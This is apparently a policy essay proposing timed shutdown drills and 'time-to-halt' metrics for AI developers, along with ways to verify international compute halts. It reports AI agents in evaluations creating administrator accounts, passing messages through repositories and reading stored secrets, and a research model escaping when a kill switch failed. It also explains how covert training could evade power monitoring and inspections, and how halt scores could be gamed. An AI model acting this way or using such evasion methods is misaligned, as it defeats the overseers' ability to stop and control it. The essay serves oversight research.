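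A useful target has milestones that outsiders can date, which "forthwith" and "immediately" do not provide. It also has a stated reason for its number, as the IAEA's inspection deadlines do. Its scoring covers accuracy as well as speed, as the NRC's drill indicator does, and includes every event, as in a contact test. The national 7-1-7 scores did not include every event.

No regulator or developer appears to use time-to-halt as an official measure, so the version below is a proposal. It takes its slowest-action rule from 7-1-7 and its accuracy requirement from the NRC. The five clocks, the coverage milestones, the pass rule and the ladder of drills are new and untested.

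### Five clocks for one order

Time-to-halt runs from the halt order to the full stop. The clock should start when the authority sends the written order, so that a company can't gain time by being slow to open it. If the company's own management gives the order, the clock starts when someone records the decision.

A single time-to-halt measure would hide too much, because different teams control different activities. Barnett and colleagues distinguish between restricting training, post-training and inference, since an authority may need to restrict only one of them. It makes sense to split inference further, because the June order led Anthropic to cut off public access, while the trouble at OpenAI in July arose in evaluations.

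| Activity | The clock stops when |
|---|---|
| Public service | No outside user gets an answer from a covered model on any platform, including partners' clouds |
| Internal use | No employee or internal agent gets an answer |
| Evaluations | Every test run has ended, along with any programs or accounts its agents created |
| Training | Every covered run, including post-training, has stopped computing |
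| Securing weights | Every known copy is in locked storage, and old access rights no longer work |

The rule for evaluations matters because ending a test can leave a lot behind. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. Separately, to secure the weights, the company moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

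"Stopped" also has to mean that the system can't restart by itself. The software that manages large computing clusters often restarts failed jobs automatically, so a run that an engineer kills at 14:00 may be running again at 14:05. The clock should keep running until someone blocks the restart.

A company could meet almost any time limit by switching off all its systems, so a drill should count as a pass only if staff stop every covered system in time and leave the others running. By that standard, Anthropic's halt in June was too broad, because the order concerned foreign users and the company cut off everyone. Narrower stops are already possible with some tools. Scribner describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a customer's entire account. A drill could test whether staff choose the right level as well as whether the halt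 mechanism works.

### The last system found

Coverage at time t is:

C(t) = systems stopped at time t ÷ all systems the order covers

T₉₀, T₉₉ and T₁₀₀ are the times at which coverage reaches 90%, 99% and 100% and stays at or above that level. Time-to-halt is T₁₀₀. The table shows invented results for a drill at one company.

| Activity | Systems covered | T₉₀ | T₉₉ | T₁₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
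| Public service | 200 | 10 min | 45 min | 4 h |
| Internal use | 500 | 20 min | 90 min | 9 h |
| Evaluations | 300 | 15 min | 50 min | 2 h |
| Training | 20 | 5 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| Securing weights | 100 | 3 h | 20 h | 6 days |

The company could truthfully announce that it stopped 90% of its public, internal, evaluation and training systems within 20 minutes. But its time-to-halt for those four activities was nine hours, or six days if the order also covered the weights.

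The earlier milestones are still worth publishing because they help locate the problem. A slow T₉₀ suggests poor shutdown tools, while a fast T₉₉ followed by a long wait for T₁₀₀ suggests that the tools work but the company doesn't know where all its models are. When there are few runs to stop, some milestones merge. With 20 training runs, for example, stopping 19 is only 95%, so T₉₉ and T₁₀₀ are the same.

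Coverage should count systems, not traffic. The checkpoint that OpenAI missed until July 29 handled few requests, so a traffic-weighted figure would have been close to 100% despite the omission. If someone finds another copy after a drill, the company should add it to the total and correct the score.

### Several developers at once

When an order covers six developers, the halt is complete only when the slowest one finishes:

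T_all = max(T₁, T₂, …, T₆)

Suppose each of six developers meets a four-hour limit 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, all six meet it about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735). For all six to meet it 95% of the time, each would have to succeed about 99.1% of the time.

The failures may not be independent, because developers rent computers from some of the same cloud providers and might receive the order through the same channel. Suppose each company's 5% failure rate includes a 3% chance of a shared fault that makes all six late. The chance that all six succeed is then about 86%, compared with 74% if failures were independent, because the failures fall on fewer occasions. But the chance that all six fail rises from about one in 64 million to about one in 33, which would be much worse if stopping even some of the developers would have helped.

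If each company measured its 95% in separate drills that never used the shared channel, the channel's 3% failure rate adds to the individual failures, and the chance of a complete halt falls to about 71%. Joint drills are the only direct way to find such shared faults. A regulator that multiplied the companies' own scores could overestimate or underestimate the chance of a complete halt.

Some schemes for stopping together would build in a shared weak point. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a safety evaluation, from a purely voluntary system to a legal requirement. In one version, a single auditor evaluates several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. Every developer's time-to-halt could then be measured from the same moment, but a late auditor would delay every developer's pause.

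### Choosing the time limit

The limit should depend on how much harm each hour of delay does. If that rate is roughly constant, then:

longest acceptable time-to-halt = (acceptable harm ÷ harm per hour) − time already spent on detection, notification and decision

Stock trading provides a rare case in which the harm per minute is known. By August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market, but a technician had missed the eighth. When trading opened, old code on that server began sending a flood of orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made over four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

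Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute, although the final amount also depended on the prices at which it got rid of the shares. A firm willing to lose $50 million at that rate would have had about five minutes to notice the fault, decide what to do and shut the system down. If noticing took one minute and deciding took two, the shutdown could have taken no more than two.

Knight's failure also illustrates most of the other rules proposed here. The update had reached seven of its eight servers, and the one that staff missed started the disaster. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. A score based only on speed would have given them credit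 for acting quickly.

Since January 2018, the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can "immediately" cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each order. Compliance staff must have access to the kill switch or be in constant contact with someone who does. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. Firms must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. When it reaches the limit, the trading system shuts off automatically until a designated person turns it back on.

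The regulation sets a time limit in seconds for the alert but none for the cancellation. This probably does little harm in trading, where software can cancel an order almost instantly. It would matter more for an AI halt in which people have to search for forgotten copies. The trading switch also can't undo what has already happened. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reversed the four million trades Knight had already made, just as ending a training run doesn't retrieve weights that someone has already copied.

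For AI, the harm per hour is far harder to estimate and differs between the five clocks. One terabyte of model weights could be copied over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, so a four-hour limit for blocking outgoing transfers would be too slow to stop a theft in progress. One extra hour of a 90-day training run adds less than 0.05% to its computation, so a limit of a few hours is probably fast enough for halting training, unless the model can use tools during training and do damage immediately.

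Evaluations could base a time limit on the July incident. On July 19, agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert. If responders took the full 30 minutes OpenAI now allows to rule out a false alarm, they would have 2 hours 10 minutes left to stop every run. A cautious regulator might halve that time, because one incident is weak evidence and future agents may work faster.

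The same approach can be used to estimate how much a faster halt is worth. If a company expects one real emergency every ten years, and each hour of delay would cost $100 million, saving an hour is worth about $10 million a year. This works for damage that money can repair. An average cost is of little use for a catastrophe, so the limit on time-to-halt has to be based on the time left before the harm becomes irreversible.

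The time limit for halting a model's public service could be longer than the limit for halting evaluations of the same model, because customers may need time to switch to another model.

### How much twenty good drills prove

A company that meets its limit in 20 drills out of 20 may still be unreliable. After n drills without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is:

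1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a company passes all 20 of its drills, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 14%. A company that fails one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of passing 20 drills in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 drills without a failure, or 93 if one of them fails. At one drill every three months, 59 drills would take almost 15 years, and the company would have replaced its models and much of its staff long before then.

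Other industries face the same problem. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that emergency shutdown systems are common and standardised at refineries and chemical plants. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, grades a shutdown function by its probability of failing when needed. The second of its four grades requires fewer than one failure in 100 demands, which would take 299 drills without a failure to show at 95% confidence. No refinery could stop production that often to test its safety system. Engineers instead test the parts separately and combine the results. For example, they may move an emergency valve part of the way without cutting off the flow.

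AI developers could do much the same, testing individual tools weekly and carrying out a full halt once or twice a year. But testing parts separately can miss faults in the connections between them, such as when a shutdown tool works correctly but relies on an outdated list of models.

Drill times give more information than a count of passes. If the limit is an hour, twenty drills that took 10 to 15 minutes are more reassuring than twenty that took 55 to 59. But this reasoning is risky for T₁₀₀, because a single forgotten copy can turn a 15-minute halt into one that takes days, and earlier quick drills give little warning of it.

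These calculations all assume that the drills resemble independent draws from the emergencies a company might face. Results from Anthropic's monitoring suggest they may not. Scribner reports that the company ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each, and that 20 escaped detection every time while eight were caught every time. The monitors' success depended heavily on the attack, so repeating one of the eight easy attacks 59 times would have produced a perfect record that revealed almost nothing about the others. Shutdown drills need varied scenarios for the same reason.

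The published score should give the number of passes, the number of drills, the slowest time and the highest plausible failure rate. A score of "20 out of 20, slowest 3 hours 10 minutes, failure rate possibly as high as 14%" is clumsier than "100%" but much harder to misread. Real halts should count too. Under a four-hour limit for ending public service, Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable in June would count as a failure, because the model was still answering 4 hours 36 minutes after the order.

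### A ladder of drills

Companies can begin with exercises that cost almost nothing and work up to stopping valuable computing. The costs below are rough illustrations.

| Drill | What staff do | Cost | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Ten people talk through an invented order for three hours | 30 hours of staff time | Whether any tool works |
| Inventory drill | Find every running or stored copy of one model within a time limit | A few days of staff time | Whether they could stop what they found |
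| Planted copy | Find and stop a harmless model that testers have hidden on little-used machines | A few days of staff time and a little computing | Whether managers would stop valuable work |
| Internal stop | Cut off staff use and evaluations of a real model for an hour | $200,000, if 2,000 researchers each lose half an hour at $200 an hour | Customers and partners' clouds |
| Public stop | Move customers from one model to an older one for an hour | At most $2.3 million in lost sales, for a service that earns $20 billion a year | Training |
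| Training stop | Stop a real training run, secure its weights and resume it | $600,000 for three hours on 100,000 chips, at $2 per chip per hour | Other developers |

Tabletop exercises are cheap but valuable because they show whether anyone knows who makes the decision to halt. In August, OpenAI said it still had to clarify, among other things, the right to pause an activity and the right to approve restarting it in incidents of this kind.

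The planted copy is probably the most worthwhile drill, because it directly tests the search for forgotten and hidden models, on which T₁₀₀ depends, and disrupts nobody. It could also be a no-notice drill, in which participants don't know the timing in advance. Before a public stop, hospitals and other critical customers would need some warning, but the engineers still wouldn't have to be told the hour.

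Stopping a training run is fairly routine. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, and 47 of them were planned. At the prices in the table, a three-hour stop would add only 0.14% to the cost of a 90-day run. Recovery from crashes and maintenance shows that engineers can restart a run, but it doesn't show that the right person can stop one on command and keep it stopped.

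Staff should also time the restart, because managers who fear a long and messy recovery will hesitate to order a halt. After the July incident, OpenAI restored a limited way for models to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed its research workloads one at a time. A significant number of workloads involving its Astra model were still paused in mid-August. Most of that delay came from new security requirements, so a drill without them should end much sooner.

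Cutting the power would be a poor final drill. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system fast enough. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. If a company refused to stop, Colgan and colleagues expect that the realistic option would be to go to court. Time-to-halt drills measure how fast a willing company can act, not how long a lawsuit would take.

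### What developers have promised and published

Developers say much more about when they would stop than about how quickly they could. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies. Eight included conditions for halting a model's development, and nine for halting its deployment. None of the conditions METR quotes sets a time limit. Microsoft, for example, commits to pausing if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, while xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

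Anthropic made the clearest promise of drills in the comparison. Version 2.2 of its safety policy, from May 2025, committed the company to "run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios", including pausing training, a security incident involving model weights, and restricting access to a model in an emergency. These scenarios cover much of the ladder above, but the policy did not say how often the exercises would happen or whether anyone would publish the results.

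Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, dated July 8, no longer includes incident exercises among its eight governance measures. Anthropic may still run them, but a reviewer can't check a commitment that the company has dropped, and the outside review that the policy provides for about once a year covers whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls work on resilience to loss of control "less developed" and names infrastructure for shutting down AI systems that are out of control as a promising direction.

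OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include the inability to reliably shut down a model. That gives OpenAI a good reason to run shutdown drills, because a failed drill would be direct evidence of a risk the company already says it assesses.

No developer appears to have published a timed shutdown drill. The available evidence comes from real events and is mostly incomplete. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable has a start time and a minimum duration. OpenAI has described pausing internal access to a long-running model and later restoring it in a limited form, but has not published how long the cut-off took. When another of its research models escaped in September, the kill switch failed, and an accurate score would have to include that failure.

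Anthropic's latest pause did not test time-to-halt either, because the company postponed a training run that had not begun. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive's explanation that the company delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. A company that can accept a six-week delay, or 1,008 hours, could also accept drills that stop a training run for three hours every quarter, which would take 84 years to add up to the same lost time.

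## How quickly a halt could be verified

After a drill or a real halt, outsiders need evidence that the activity has stopped. No independent body seems to have published such evidence for the two AI shutdowns of 2026 described above. The AI Kill Switch Act would require verification but would not set a deadline for it. Rival governments would need much stronger evidence than customers do, because each would suspect the other of training in secret.

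Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (single arithmetic steps), slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

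### Three clocks

Verifying a halt involves three intervals that are easy to confuse. The first runs from the claimed halt to the first independent evidence that the declared sites have stopped. The second, time-to-verify, also starts at the claimed halt but ends only when an independent party confirms that all covered sites have stopped, including any undeclared ones. The third applies if someone secretly resumes, and runs from the restart until inspectors discover it.

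Suppose a developer claims at noon on Monday to have halted training at its 20 declared data centres. Power meters confirm this at 19 of them by 1 p.m., and an inspector reaches the last at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, so checking the declared sites took 45 hours. Six weeks later, purchase records lead inspectors to a 21st site that is still training, which means the developer's time-to-halt was wrong. The 45 hours is still correct for the declared sites, but the time-to-verify is already more than six weeks and increasing.

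The third clock, the time from a restart to its detection, is hard to measure because inspectors don't know the date of a restart they never detect. An authority could test it by starting a harmless training run at a declared site without telling the inspectors, then timing how long they take to notice.

### What each check observes

The speeds in this table for chip inventories, power meters and hidden sites come from the papers discussed in this section. The others are rough estimates.

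| Check | What it observes | How soon it could give an answer | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips exist, and where | 1 day for the largest clusters, up to 2 years for the smallest | Sales records do, but no international register |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are present and running | Hours if inspectors are already there, days if not | Yes, given access |
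| Power meters | Whether a site draws power in the pattern of training | 5 minutes to a day | Meters do, but the detection method has only run on simulated data |
| Network limits | Whether chips can exchange data fast enough to train together | Immediately, once installed | Nearly |
| Records of computing work | Whether the chips did what their operator declared | Days to weeks after the work | No |
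| Satellite images and electricity data | Undeclared sites | Days to weeks for large sites, months to years for small ones | Yes for large sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and the people in them | Unpredictable | Yes |

On-site inspection is the simplest check. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), it could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in to count chips and install cameras. If a halt requires a site to switch off all its chips, an inspector can confirm in an afternoon that they are off.

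A halt that bans training but lets companies keep serving customers is harder to check, since the chips stay on. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes monitoring a site's power use for a regular cycle. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls in step. Answering users' questions produces no such cycle. In simulations, the detector identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods when no large run was under way.

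An operator could try to disguise the rhythm of a training run. Against the best disguise the researchers found, the detector caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. In a small experiment, the disguise also roughly doubled the computing needed. If inspectors thought there was a 10% chance that a site was secretly training this way, a day without an alarm would lower that estimate to about 1.4%. Watching for longer would probably help little, because about one in eight of the disguised runs would probably have escaped the test indefinitely. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the detector, so an alarm would justify sending an inspector but would not prove a violation.

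Scher and Thiergart consider network limits especially promising. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128 and allow only a slow connection between groups. Each group could still run models for users but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

Inspectors could learn more from records of computing work. The operator would log every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip time was too little for a violation, which is a demanding standard. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Even if the operator could account for 90% of them, the remaining 720,000 would be just enough for a banned run of 10^24 operations if each chip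 performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

None of these checks finds a site that inspectors do not know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks whistleblowers first among methods for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has a working model to copy. It gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a whistleblower might come forward on the first day or never, so nobody can set a deadline that depends on one.

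### The time limits in MIRI's draft

The draft agreement would give countries 120 days to find, register and bring under monitoring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser was not satisfied, the agreement's Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

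The 24 hours begin only when the council decides, and the draft sets no limit on how long that takes. The council's decisions also require consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. That is a serious flaw in a system meant to reassure each about the other. The draft models these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the inspected country cannot refuse. Even so, Scher notes that no country has ever demanded such an inspection under the convention.

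An appendix to the draft has a more detailed schedule for bringing clusters under monitoring, starting with the largest.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the banned 10^24 operations | Monitoring begins by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 days | Year 2 |

Except in the first row, each deadline is close to the time a cluster of that size would need to break the rule. The IAEA uses the same reasoning to link its inspection dates to the time needed to make bomb parts. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a banned run in under three hours, so inspectors would have to be inside the largest data centres before the agreement took effect. The two-year allowance for the smallest clusters is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the main text.

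### A deadline from breakout time

The rule from nuclear inspections applies here too: the time between checks, plus the time to confirm a violation and respond to it, must not exceed the breakout time. For a training run, the breakout time is easy to estimate:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

A run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's limit, would take about 289 days on 10,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 operations a second. On 100,000 of these chips, it would take about 29 days. The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is realistic for a large run.

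Suppose inspectors need seven days to confirm a violation and governments need another 14 to stop it. The longest acceptable gap between checks is then the training time minus 21 days. Seven days is optimistic, because the draft allows five days for an explanation and one for access, which leaves one day for the council to decide and the inspectors to look. Fourteen days would be very fast compared with the 454 days the IAEA's board took to report Iran to the Security Council.

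| Chips unaccounted for | Time for a run of 10^26 operations | Longest gap between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 579 days | 558 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 268 days |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 37 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 8 days |
| 200,000 | 14 days | None is short enough |

If more than about 138,000 chips were missing, even a check that raised the alarm instantly would be too late. Below that number, inspectors could check less often if they found some of the missing chips. For example, tracing half of 100,000 missing chips would let them check every 37 days instead of every eight. An authority with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a better inventory than from faster inspections.

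Public records of chip ownership are not yet good enough to verify a halt quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses, and intelligence agencies may know where many of them are. But if a single government secretly controlled one in seven of these untraced chips, it would have enough to finish a prohibited AI project before anyone could respond.

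These times also depend on the assumed speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. Scher and colleagues assume about 10^15, because newer training methods use less precise arithmetic that runs faster. At that speed, 10,000 chips would finish in 117 days, and the longest gap between checks would fall from 268 days to 96.

### What shortens the deadline

More efficient training has the same effect as extra chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 289 days to train on 10,000 chips this year would take 96 days next year and 32 the year after. With the same 21 days for confirmation and response, the gap between checks would have to shrink from 268 days to 75, then 11. The draft would restrict research partly to slow this trend, but an authority would still need to recalculate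 its deadlines regularly.

Restrictions on research are hard to verify because some of it needs little computing power. Scher cites an analysis of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of them with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, an amount he calls "effectively undetectable". Testing whether an idea works at large scale takes far more computing power and is easier to detect. For the early stages, though, there is no useful breakout time, and inspectors would have to rely on people telling them about the work.

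A run that was nearly complete when the halt began needs much less time to finish. If 90% of the 10^26 operations were already done, 100,000 chips could finish the rest in under three days. The draft would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 operations, which 10,000 chips would reach in about seven hours. Periodic visits can't enforce such a limit. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring, or control of the saved weights so that nobody could resume the run.

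The calculation also does not cover models that already exist. A developer that kept using a dangerous model would need no training run, so the breakout time would be zero. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement has held up poorly, because by June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

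### How long a covert run could stay hidden

How easily a data centre can be detected depends mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. However, they could not rule out that a government was concealing one with 10,000 to 100,000. A run of 10^26 operations would take 289 days at the bottom of that range and 29 days at the top.

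Conventional sites are probably a bigger worry than exotic hiding places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a data centre on the seabed is technically feasible but very hard to maintain, and that an ordinary industrial building would be simpler. A developer might also split a training run across many small sites. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that this weakens any rule based on cluster size.

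Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, comes closest to estimating how long such a network would last. He allows US inspectors two years to find it, because a longer training run would not be worth starting. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a long run eventually falls behind one started later with better technology. The longest worthwhile run would be about 740 days under a treaty that slowed progress, and about four and a half months at today's pace.

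In Parshall's main scenario, a run of 10^26 operations is spread over about 130 small sites, hidden among 235,000 businesses that use enough electricity to mask them. He finds that about 2,650 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The arithmetic matches the IAEA's formula for sampling cans of plutonium. At that inspection rate, inspectors would have an even chance of finding a site within about five and a half months. Hurrying wouldn't help the developer much, because finishing in a quarter of the time takes four times as many sites, which makes each inspection four times as likely to find one.

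Smaller runs are harder to catch. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 such sites, and finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year, or 40,000 on more pessimistic assumptions. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year, so inspections on that scale are imaginable but expensive.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise a hidden site whenever they visit one, and that they can trust the electricity data. Parshall applies them to a government policing its own territory. A foreign rival could not rely on them, because a government running a secret project could falsify its own data. MIRI's draft would also cap challenge inspections at 20 per country per year. Over two years, 40 visits to randomly chosen sites would have about a 2% chance of finding one of the 130. Foreign inspectors would need a lead from a spy, an employee or satellite images before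 they set out.

Detection may get harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training across scattered sites keeps improving, the physical signs of a frontier run "could erode within a decade".

### Building it before a crisis

Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research before anyone could use them. Scher and colleagues expect that it would take two to five years to develop security features that let chips report reliably on their own use. Adding the features to existing chips might take another year or two, so a government that waited for an emergency to start this work would not have them in time.

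Without early research, inspectors could still verify a halt crudely. Where they can't tell permitted work from banned work, MIRI's draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. This needs no new technology, but it would also shut down every harmless service that ran on those chips. The practical benefit of early research is therefore a narrower halt, which governments would be more willing to order. Early chip tracking has a separate benefit, because every untracked chip sold in the meantime is one more that inspectors must later find. The investment could be wasted if nobody ever agrees to a halt, or if training changes so much that counting chips no longer works.

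The strongest resistance is likely to come from people who would have to live under the system. The draft would place foreign inspectors in private data centres and show them the code and data for any training run above 10^22 operations. Officials would interview AI researchers and track where they worked. Scher's list of further options includes polygraph tests, whose reliability scientists have not established, and monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak secrets. They respond to the worry about authoritarian abuse by arguing that uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

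Some checks reveal much less than others. A power meter outside a building shows roughly what kind of work the chips are doing but none of the data. Inspectors could review code on site but not be allowed to take copies. Such limits protect trade secrets reasonably well and may be enough for most companies.

Military and intelligence data centres are harder to check. The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks. Governments would probably refuse anything stricter, but they could also hide a training run most easily at these sites.

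## How an AI halt differs from the precedents, and what the metrics would miss

A government can defeat a halt outright by hiding a training run at a military site. A company facing a time limit can quietly improve its score without getting any better at stopping. The best-studied example of such gaming comes from England's ambulance services, which for two decades had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes.

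### The eight-minute ambulance target

The government set the eight-minute target in 1996 and wanted every ambulance trust, the public body that runs a local service, to meet it by March 2001. Only three of 32 did. From 2002, ministers gave each trust a yearly rating of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on the target. A trust with no stars faced public shaming, and its chief executive could lose their job. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that 26 of 31 trusts met the target by 2004–05.

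Some of that improvement was false. Government inspectors counted how many calls each trust had recorded at each response time. The count should fall gradually as the times get longer, but at some trusts it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) concludes that staff had probably reclassified times of eight to nine minutes as less than eight. The inspectors found "corrected" times at about a third of trusts. One trust had a spike at every minute, but only because its staff rounded the times.

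It was harder to prove that calls had been reclassified. Each trust decided for itself which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls it put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues changed a call's category to suit the response time, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006 an audit found that six of 31 trusts had recorded times inaccurately, and that some had changed a call's urgency after the job to fit the time achieved.

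Exposure did not always stop the cheating. In Wiltshire, control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 calls about life-threatening emergencies between April 2005 and July 2006, even though inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who studied the British government's failed attempt to control inflation through targets for the money supply. The law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control, because people change their behaviour. The ambulance target rested on a real pattern, since a Scottish study estimated that 8–10% of patients in cardiac arrest would survive, instead of 6%, if crews reached them within five to eight minutes. That improvement depends on crews arriving sooner, so changing a recorded time from 8:20 to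 7:59 would not produce it.

Gaming probably explains only part of the improvement. The inspectors estimated that corrections added at most 6% to a trust's performance, while performance had risen by up to 20%. They had no similar estimate for reclassified calls.

By 2017, the worst distortions caused by the ambulance response-time target were within the rules. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), the letter that recommended replacing the target, explains that the first vehicle to arrive stopped the clock. For a quarter of patients who needed hospital treatment, that vehicle, often a motorbike, could not take them there. Controllers sometimes sent three or four vehicles to one call to make sure they met the target, according to NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017). The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* had already attributed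 millions of unnecessary journeys to the focus on speed.

The replacement requires crews to reach the most urgent patients in seven minutes on average, and 90% of them within 15 minutes. Every minute of delay raises the average, whereas under the old measure an arrival after nine minutes counted the same as one after 40. For less urgent patients who need transport, the response time ends only when the vehicle that will carry them arrives. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* (2018) found no serious incidents attributable to the change, although more calls than expected fell into the second most urgent category.

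Improving how ambulance response times were measured did not add ambulances. Crews last met the seven-minute average standard for first-category calls in April 2021. The average for second-category calls, which has an 18-minute standard, reached 1 hour 33 minutes in December 2022. The health service then added an easier 30-minute goal, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025). In July 2026 the average was 8 minutes for the first category and 29 minutes 49 seconds for the second, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026). The second figure misses the original standard by almost 12 minutes but would meet the easier goal by 11 seconds.

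### How a company could game a halt score

Most of the tricks in England's health service have a likely equivalent in AI.

| What people did in England | What an AI company could do | Best available remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed late response times | Record a stop earlier than it happened | An outside timekeeper, using a cloud provider's logs or a power meter |
| Changed a call's category afterwards | Define the covered systems narrowly, or drop a slow one from the list | An auditor who fixes the list beforehand and checks a random sample of what the company left out |
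| Stopped the clock with a motorbike | Close the public website and call it a halt | A separate clock for each activity |
| Allegedly stationed ambulances in towns at the expense of rural patients | Run drills on idle clusters | An auditor who picks the cluster at random |
| Brought extra staff into hospitals while officials measured waiting times | Put the best engineers on duty for an announced drill | No-notice drills |

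Bevan and Hood compare random checks to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. A regulator could likewise publish its rules and how many drills it will run each year but keep the dates secret.

Another check is to compare speed with a result that is harder to fake. Bevan and Hamblin suggest comparing ambulance response times with how often patients' circulation returned after a cardiac arrest. If response times improved and this rate did not, someone should ask how the ambulance trust had achieved its times. For a halt, an auditor could compare the reported times with a data centre's power use. This would work for a large training run, but stopping one small model would barely change the power use.

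A company may also have a reason to halt more slowly than it could. Soviet planners based each year's targets on the previous year's output, so factory managers avoided exceeding the plan by much. A developer that stops in 20 minutes when the limit is four hours might similarly fear that the limit will be cut to 20 minutes. Regulators can remove this fear by basing the limit on the harm that each hour of delay would cause.

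### Too few events

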